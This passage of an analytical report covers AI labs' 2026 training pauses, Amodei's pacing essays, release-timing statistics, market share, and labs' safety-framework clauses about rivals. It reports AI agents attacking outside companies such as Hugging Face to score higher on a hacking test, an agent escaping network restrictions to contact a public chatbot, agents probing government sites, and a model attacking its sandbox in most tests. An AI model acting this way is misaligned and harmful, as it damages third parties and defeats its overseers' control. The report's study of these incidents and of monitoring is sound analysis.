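This conflicts with Landolt and colleagues' case for giving defenders a long head start, but their model counts attacks on software and leaves out what the lab does with the AI during that time. A head start looks good if criminals are the main danger, but it does little and may make things worse if the main danger is AI-run research inside the labs.

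### OpenAI's Astra slowdown

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of outside companies, including the model-hosting service Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a hacking test. Altman said that he felt the breach "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from the same month signed by 1,386 employees of frontier labs, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

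On August 7 OpenAI disclosed that its next model, Astra, had done so well in early tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI's safety framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. OpenAI therefore had less choice than Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview.

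OpenAI reported on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the part of later training that rewards good outputs, on its latest models intended for release. The Astra results probably didn't cause this pause, since Altman was already talking about one by July 30. The results did lead to stricter security rules for all work on Astra, and many jobs stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to better-protected systems.

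OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted this run on August 28 and that the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. So this part of the slowdown did not delay the model that was about to go on sale.

By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the Critical level. The model got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-supervised test, it wrote an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. All this evidence comes from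 OpenAI, but a company has little reason to invent a finding that obliges it to delay a product.

Astra went on sale on September 3 with its most advanced hacking functions restricted. OpenAI warned that its monitors might also stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users could review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the API would end instead of pausing.

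### What the first pause cost and bought

OpenAI wrote that its new security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). That is a small sum for a frontier lab, and it doesn't include the lost research time.

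The pause's most lasting effect may be the monitoring that OpenAI now does. Automated systems check what its models do with tools during training and evaluation, and OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed supply of chips, the company can do only about 83 percent as much of this work (100/120). The two-week pause took up less than 4 percent of a year, so the monitoring will reduce this part of OpenAI's research more than the pause did if it stays in place.

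Businesses adopted Astra quickly, so the delay seems to have done little harm to sales. OpenAI might have won even more customers with an August launch, but it never published an original date, so nobody outside the company can say how late Astra was.

OpenAI reported large safety improvements. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. But OpenAI attributes these improvements to several long-running projects, some of which began before reinforcement learning, so the pause can explain only part of them.

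### A second pause in September

The new precautions did not prevent another escape. On September 20 an agent being trained to search for information got around OpenAI's network restrictions through a poorly filtered system for looking up internet addresses, and contacted a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and staff intervened soon afterwards. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than July's.

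On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any internal use of them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* mentions another cause for concern, which is that OpenAI's agents had been probing government websites in unexpected ways. ChatGPT and the API kept running, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, two days after the escape. A lab can therefore pause development without missing a launch, and it can also withhold a model while development continues.

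OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped. It had already penalised this kind of behaviour during that run, so it planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. A lab can lose more by scrapping a run than by pausing it, because it has to discard the work already done.

By October 23 OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*), so the pause lasted less than five weeks. It did not keep OpenAI from competing that autumn, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17.

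Six days before the escape, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman thought shifting attention to safety would have drawbacks. He considered them worth accepting to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

### Amodei's two essays

Altman was responding to the first of Amodei's pacing essays, published on September 12. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had become much faster since about the summer. Second, the Hugging Face attack made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

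He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now there was plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Giving evaluators access doesn't slow a lab down, but it makes a later promise to slow down easier to check.

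In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced measures that do affect timing. Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It would also delay general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

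The labs' measures in 2026 fell on different parts of the process:

| Measure | Training | Use inside the lab | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (April) | No announced slowdown | Continued | Selected partners only |
| OpenAI, Astra (August) | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning; longer hold on the largest run | Only under stricter security | Later, with some functions restricted |
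| OpenAI, second pause (September) | Stopped for the latest models | No use with tools | Continued |
| Anthropic, new measures (November) | Pretraining at least six weeks later | 14-day wait before capabilities research | On hold for new frontier models |

Anthropic's November measures only partly meet the standard of *Beware delaying public deployment*. Later pretraining and the 14-day wait slow work inside the lab. But the hold on releases has no fixed end, so once the 14 days are over, Anthropic could use a new model for research long before the public gets it.

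Besides delaying the pretraining run, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. They may stay on those projects after the run begins, which would make the total slowdown greater than the six-week delay.

Investors did not seem alarmed. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had fallen below their initial price a few days before, so one morning's rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay, though it does count against the idea that they will always punish a lab for delaying.

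### How six weeks become two or three days

In the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The number is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Its staff can keep using existing models to find better training methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they discover. Anthropic mainly loses the extra help the new model would have given during those six weeks. If the new model would make research 6 percent faster, Anthropic would lose 0.06 × 42, or about 2.5 days of progress, by going without it for 42 days. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's simulation, but it shows how a long delay can set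 research back by only a few days. If the new model would double the speed of research, Anthropic would lose 42 days of progress from the same delay.

The waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. The two sets of results are:

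| Wait before using each new model for research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The effect of waiting grows over time because each late model also delays the models it would have helped build. But the effect stays modest because the lab can keep using its previous model, which is only a little worse. Even a 60-day wait gains about a third of a year, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for.

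Häggström compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous stage, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

These estimates are medians from simulations whose results vary widely. They also measure only delay, whereas Anthropic says it wants the six weeks to improve security and alignment. A lab that uses the time to prevent the theft of its model weights could reduce the danger without delaying the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland also sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.

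The two-to-three-day figure also excludes any response from rivals. If OpenAI and Google ignore the delay and one of them would have reached the dangerous capabilities first anyway, the delay could have no effect on the world. If they copy it exactly but continue their other research, each probably loses only a few days of progress too. Anthropic's example would matter much more if it led to an agreement that limited research itself.

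*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. But if the delay slows progress by only a few days, it can't shorten Anthropic's technical lead by six weeks. The two claims can both be true only if they refer to different delays. Anthropic's next flagship product may well come out six weeks later, while the research that leads to more dangerous models loses much less time.

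### Should the leading company set the pace?

Amodei defends acting alone with the idea of a "race to the top", in which one lab shows that a careful practice is possible and competition then makes others adopt it. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the press can apply similar pressure.

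Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the recruiting effect is real and usually good. But he thinks Anthropic is setting off two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He believes even the best lab's precautions are inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. He also cites Amodei's concession that a lab in second place can still influence others. If so, the need for influence is a weaker reason to stay in front. He says Anthropic sometimes, but not always, accepts short-term losses to do the right thing.

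Pausing avoids part of this problem, because a lab that slows down sets an example without advancing the frontier. A pause is also much harder to copy than most safety practices, because a rival can match an evaluation programme by hiring people but can match a six-week delay only by losing six weeks itself.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's influence over the rules. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower one, and that the company's concern had not led it to delay going public. He thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they hindered it.

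Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Evaluators invited by an AI lab would probably earn far less than the employees beside them, and many would end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment support part of this criticism, because the company still decided what outsiders could learn.

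Karpf's argument is strongest against a common speed limit, which could protect the leader by making it harder for others to catch up. It is weaker against the November delay, which binds only Anthropic. Anthropic's lead was also insecure when Karpf was writing, since customers were already moving to Astra. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier lab. That would address the complaint that evaluators depend on an invitation, but not the complaint about pay.

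Lifland supports mandatory evaluators but thinks both of Amodei's essays ask for too little. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

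### What rivals did after each pause

When OpenAI described its first pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. By late September, it had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, frozen some of its reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reports. This partial slowdown came after Anthropic's own models had broken out of security tests, so the company would have had reason to slow down even if OpenAI had never paused.

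Amodei's first essay got a much quicker response. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the promise to admit evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). By that evening the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind had also expressed support (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed the idea two days before. A lab commits to very little by supporting a coordinated slowdown before anyone has written down the terms. In October Altman went through three pacing proposals with his staff, all of which the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree.

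OpenAI's September pause did not visibly slow its rivals. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the escape, before OpenAI announced the pause. Google knew about the pause when it announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of the month. Both companies had probably planned these launches long before, so the launches don't prove that either tried to exploit OpenAI's trouble. They also don't show whether either company slowed the training of later models, which is where a matching pause would have its effect.

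Rivals did not learn of Anthropic's pretraining delay until the last day of November, so they could not have responded to it earlier. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz, writing two days after Amodei's announcement, says that OpenAI also wants to pace. But neither of OpenAI's earlier pauses was a response to a rival's restraint. The first followed the Hugging Face attack, and the second followed another escape, even though Altman had endorsed pacing eight days earlier. If OpenAI or Google postponed a pretraining run without a similar incident, that would be much better evidence that one lab's delay can slow another.

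## What release dates and market shares show

Launch dates are public even when labs don't disclose why they chose them. If labs often time launches against each other, their launches should fall closer together than they would if the schedules were unrelated. Figures on spending and customers can also give some idea of how much a lab earns by launching first.

### How many launches coincide by chance

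Suppose a rival makes 12 major releases a year on random days. The chance that at least one falls in a given seven-day window is 1 − (1 − 7/365)^12, or 21 percent. With two such rivals, the chance is 37 percent.

Same-day matches are rarer. If labs launch at random on the year's 261 weekdays, a given launch has a 4.5 percent chance of sharing its day with one from a particular rival. The chance rises to 11 percent if the labs use only Tuesdays and Thursdays, which they favour. If they also all launch at the same hour of the morning, every same-day match will look like a coordinated clash.

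To test this on real launches, we need a list of releases that weren't selected for being close together. The research group Epoch AI publishes one to track AI progress. From January 1, 2025, to August 13, 2026, it has 47 dates on which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released at least one model, and 35 of them were Tuesdays or Thursdays. Some of these models were minor, so the table below also gives a count that excludes open-weight models and those whose names mark them as small or cheap (mini, nano, Flash, Haiku and Instant).

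| | All 47 dates | 30 larger releases |
|---|---|---|
| A rival released on the same day or in the six days before | 17 (36%) | 8 (27%) |
| Expected if schedules were unrelated | 14.6 (31%) | 6.1 (20%) |
| Same-day pairs | 2 | 1 |
| Expected, given the labs' preferred weekdays | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The expected figures use the same formula as before. For example, OpenAI's two rivals had 31 release dates in the 590 days, so each OpenAI launch had a 31 percent chance of a match.

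Both lists have slightly more near-matches than expected, but chance would produce an excess this large about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5 came out seven days after Claude Opus 4.7, just outside the window. Widening the window by a day raises the full count to 19, against an expected 16.2, which is no more convincing.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* earlier found that the leader's frontier releases came a median of one week after a rival's. That finding also looks less striking because random timing would give the same median if rivals together made about 36 releases a year. Epoch's table lists 37 releases from Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in the year to August 13, 2026.

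### What the dates can show about motive

The test would miss a moderate amount of deliberate timing. Labs would have had to time about nine of the 47 launches to match a rival's date for the count to rise clearly above chance. Some labs may also have moved launches to avoid a rival, as film studios try to do, so matching and avoiding could both be common and cancel out in the total.

However, shared habits make launches coincide more often, even if no lab is watching the others. None of the three labs released anything between December 17, 2025, and February 5, 2026. When every lab avoids the same weeks, more launches fall in the remaining ones.

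The two same-day pairs came out on August 5, 2025 (OpenAI's open-weight model and Claude Opus 4.1) and February 5, 2026. Unrelated schedules would produce about two such pairs in 19 months. The second pair was suspicious because the launches came within half an hour of each other, but Epoch records only the day, not the time. The day can also be wrong, as with GPT-5.1, which Epoch lists under November 13, 2025, a day after its release.

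In the busier autumn of 2026, from September to November, three of the six main launches by OpenAI and Anthropic came on the same day as a launch by the other company or within a week after it, about twice as many as expected. But six launches are too few for a test, and they attracted attention partly because of their timing. The dates are therefore consistent with labs sometimes reacting to each other or never doing so. To tell whether a lab reacted in a particular case, we still need evidence about its plans.

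### Checking Qi's predictions

Qi predicts from the release-race model that major launches will cluster. The model does not imply this, because in its consistent solution one lab releases months after the other. Qi's evidence is also weak. The first examples, GPT-4 in March 2023, Gemini in December 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024, are nine months and then three months apart.

In November 2025, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within 12 days, from GPT-5.1 on November 12 to Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. Qi calls these launches the most striking confirmation but gives the span as six days. At the release rates in Epoch's table, four labs with unrelated schedules would all release within 12 days of each other about once every year or two. The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) reports a tighter cluster in early September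 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released major models in the same week.

A second prediction is that the gaps between releases will shrink as more labs reach the frontier. Qi points out that GPT-3.5 came 29 months after GPT-3, and GPT-4 only four months after that. Continuing the series spoils the pattern, because GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4. Counting all the dates in Epoch's table for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gives a better test:

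| Period | Release dates | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 46 days |
| 2024 | 18 | 20 days |
| 2025 | 28 | 13 days |
| January 1 to August 13, 2026 | 19 | 12 days |

The gaps did shrink, although Epoch may have missed more of the older models. Whether competition was the cause is much less clear. The labs also had far more money and chips each year, and they learned to update a model without training a new one from scratch. New competitors kept arriving in 2026, yet the gaps hardly changed.

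Qi also expects a lab with a large improvement to hold its model longer, and a lab with a small improvement to release quickly before rivals catch up. OpenAI's record-setting models don't follow this pattern. GPT-5 Pro came 61 days after GPT-5 and gained 0.3 points on Epoch's index, while GPT-5.4 Pro came 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex and gained 2.3. This is only a rough check, because the prediction is about how long a lab holds a finished model, and release dates don't show when a model was finished.

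Qi predicts that labs will release earlier in markets where customers switch providers less easily, such as business API access, than in consumer chatbots. OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5, releasing them to paying ChatGPT users before offering them through the API. It delayed API access for security reasons, which Qi's model does not include.

### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

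A lab can stay ahead for longer than any of its models. Epoch's September table also has 17 changes, and in eight of them OpenAI replaced a model of its own. Counting only changes from one lab to another gives these leads:

| Lab | Took the lead | Days in front |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 200 |
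| Google | March 31, 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | 86 |

The median is 84 days. OpenAI's last three leads each lasted about six or seven months because it released several models in that time. A lab that wants to stay ahead therefore does better to keep releasing models than to save one excellent model for the right moment.

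These leads are less certain than the dates suggest. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 162.5 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, but Epoch's 90 percent ranges for both scores run from about 159 to 165. In an earlier version of Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points, which would mean OpenAI kept the lead in June.

Anthropic's lead in the table ends with the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points on Epoch's index, to Fable 5.1's 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), put Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 overall and level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost 60 percent less per token.

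Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index the day after Astra's launch and again on October 27, so its scores can't be joined into one series. The October version started with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place at 58 and Astra at 57. A day later, the restricted Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59. Fable 5.2, released on November 9, then replaced it.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. It scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra but ranked second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first on a different set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore both truthfully advertise the best model by choosing which test to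 cite.

### What Astra's launch earned OpenAI

Astra is the best recent case for measuring how much spending a launch attracts. About two weeks after its release, it accounted for roughly 13 percent of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, a corporate expense platform, compared with about 8 percent for Claude Fable, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of AI models, told Reuters that its users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's that week. OpenAI had not led on that measure for more than two and a half years.

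Ramp also counts how many American businesses pay each lab anything at all in a month, and this changed much less. The August figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The October ones, from which the September ones follow, come from Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*:

| Month (2026) | Paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
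| September | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

OpenAI gained 0.8 percentage points in the month of Astra's launch, up from 0.1 the month before. It stayed flat in October, while Anthropic gained 1.1 points after releasing Opus 5.5 in late September.

Both measures can be right. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it made any payment during the month. A company that moves 90 percent of its spending from Claude to Astra therefore still counts as a customer of both labs. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI receive from Ramp's customers, so a few large companies can change the spending shares within days.

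The November 2025 launches don't support the idea that the first lab to launch wins. OpenAI launched first, and its share of businesses fell from 35.8 to 34.8 percent that month, according to Ramp's October figures and *Business AI adoption flatlines*. Google launched six days later and gained 0.7 percentage points. Anthropic launched last and gained 0.8 points, but the launch can explain little of that growth, because Opus 4.5 was on sale for only a week of November and Anthropic had already gained 2.1 points in October.

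Over a longer period, OpenAI's early start did not keep it in the lead. ChatGPT made OpenAI the first big supplier to businesses, but Anthropic overtook it in April 2026 with a 34.4 percent share by Ramp's count. Anthropic had quadrupled its share in a year, while VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's rose by only 0.3 percent.

Anthropic's growth doesn't seem to have depended on leading the general rankings. Reuters puts its annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI had the top model on Epoch's index for about three-quarters of those seven months. Customers may care more about how well a model does particular work than about its overall score. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Large companies also told Wang and colleagues, in a survey discussed below, that Anthropic's models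 had improved quickly at software development.

### Do customers stay with whoever came first?

A head start is worth more if customers seldom leave. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that in one year only 11 percent of business teams changed their model provider, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already had. If those changes are spread evenly over the year, about 0.4 percent of teams change provider in any two weeks, so a lab that launches two weeks before its rival has very few existing customers to take from other providers.

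New spending matters far more than switching. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses' AI spending grew from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, so about four-fifths of the later total was new. Slow switching makes a rival's customers hard to win. It also makes undecided customers more valuable, because a lab that has the best model when a company makes its first large commitment could keep that company for years.

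Some OpenRouter users stay with the model they started with. About 40 percent of those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, the month it came out, were still using it five months later, a far larger share than among people who started later. The same was true of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. Among GPT-4o mini users, only those who started at its launch in July 2024 stayed in large numbers. One explanation is that these people had a task no earlier model could do, built their software around the first model that could, and saw no reason to change.

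If so, the advantage goes to the first model that does a job well enough, which need not be the first model released. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available in an earlier version since March. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never gained a loyal group, even among their first users. People who try a model in its first weeks may also be more committed developers, who would have stayed with whatever they chose. Even in the most loyal groups, most users had left after five months.

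In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) also used OpenRouter's data and found that use of a new model rises quickly and then settles within weeks. Some launches mainly brought in new users, while others drew users from competing models. A lab that delays by a month could therefore launch after most of a rival's growth has happened, but it might still get its own burst of adoption.

Release order matters less when customers buy from several labs. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 large companies and found that 81 percent were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68 percent less than a year before. Such a company can try a rival's new model without giving up its current supplier.

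This has spread quickly, according to Ramp's figures. Early in 2026, Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 percent of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year earlier. By October, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, but only 56.8 percent paid for any AI. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), or half of the businesses paying for AI.

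Customers can buy from several suppliers without switching models at every launch. Wang and colleagues found many companies still running older OpenAI models because they worked well enough, and reported that switching was getting harder. The investors who told Reuters that Astra was no great threat to Anthropic expected customers to switch slowly and the lead to change again. If they are right, a lab loses little by releasing one model a few weeks late but could lose a lot by falling behind for several generations.

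Investors in the labs carried out two of these surveys, and each found the lab it had invested in ahead, so the results need some caution. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of businesses' API spending and OpenAI 31 percent. Wang and colleagues work for an investor in OpenAI, and their January survey estimates that OpenAI receives about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models. Both could be right, because the surveys cover different months and different buyers, and the second leaves out AI coding start-ups.

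### Why the effect of timing is hard to isolate

Several things about Astra's launch could have raised spending on OpenAI, whether the model appeared two days after Fable 5.1 or two weeks before it. Customers got a better model, the press covered it heavily, and OpenAI had just spent a month explaining that it was powerful enough to be dangerous. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra matched Fable 5 on coding tasks at less than half the cost per task.

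Monthly figures make it harder to separate the effects of individual launches. Fable 5.1, Astra, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all launched in September 2026, so the change in Ramp's count from August to September combines the effects of all five. OpenRouter's weekly data can separate some of them, but its users are mostly developers who can switch models unusually easily.

Price changes also distort the spending shares. If two labs each sell $100 of tokens and one then cuts its price by 20 percent, its share of spending falls from 50 to 44 percent even if both sell as many tokens as before. Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21 percent in about a month that autumn. A lab that cuts its price in response to a rival's launch may therefore appear to have lost customers even if it kept them all.

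A better estimate would need launches that were rescheduled for reasons unrelated to the model's quality or to competition, such as a power failure or a delayed government review. Researchers could also compare customers who got the same model at different times. For example, OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to subscribers before opening the API, so companies that depended on the API had to wait. If many of them bought more from Anthropic during the wait and kept doing so afterwards, the delay would be the likely cause. OpenAI and Anthropic could each do part of this calculation with their own sales records, but neither has published the results of one.

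## What the labs' own rules say about rivals

Release dates seldom show whether a rival's launch changed a lab's plans, but some labs have published rules in their safety frameworks on what such a launch would allow them to do. These rules bind a lab only loosely, since it can rewrite its own framework. They still show which arguments about rivals the lab is prepared to accept from its staff.

### Judging a release by the risk it adds

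Most of these rules rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1 percent when no lab sells a dangerous model without safeguards, 5 percent when one lab does and 5.5 percent when two do. The first lab to release adds 4 percentage points, while the second adds only half a point because most attackers who want such a model already have one. If the second lab spent three months improving its safeguards before launch, it would lose customers and the public would hardly be safer.

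Once both models are on sale, though, each lab can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would lower the risk by only 0.5 points, even though withdrawing both would lower it by 4.5 points. If each lab counts only the risk it adds, neither takes responsibility for the remaining 3.5 points.

The reasoning also fits misuse better than accidents. An attacker needs only one model, so a second one adds little danger. But if two labs each have an independent 5 percent chance of disastrously losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 9.75 percent, so the second lab adds nearly as much danger as the first. A rival's recklessness is therefore a weak reason for a lab to accept the risk of losing control of its own model.

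### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has included a rule about rivals' models since version 2, dated April 15, 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, with two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. If another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in the same area.

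OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

A rumour or an announced launch date is therefore not enough. OpenAI would have to wait until the rival had built or released its model, and then find out how good the safeguards were. A rival's release also doesn't change how OpenAI classifies its own models. OpenAI measures the High level for biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a model can't drop below that level just because rivals now sell something equally dangerous.

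Under another, looser passage, OpenAI's internal safety advisory group considers the "baseline risk" from rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds when it assesses the safeguards for a release. OpenAI does not promise to announce when this affects the group's advice, or to stay stricter than the rival. A competitor's launch could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI using the formal clause. The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject.

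OpenAI appears never to have used the clause, since it has not publicly acknowledged doing so. Its wording also seems unchanged. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own post that day, OpenAI promised to add its new monitoring, alignment and security measures to the framework, and did not mention rivals.

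OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When Astra reached that level in September 2026, OpenAI was still linking to its announcement of the 2025 version.

In its 2018 charter, by contrast, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. In a more recent, vaguer statement of its principles, the company says it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

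### Anthropic's promise to pause

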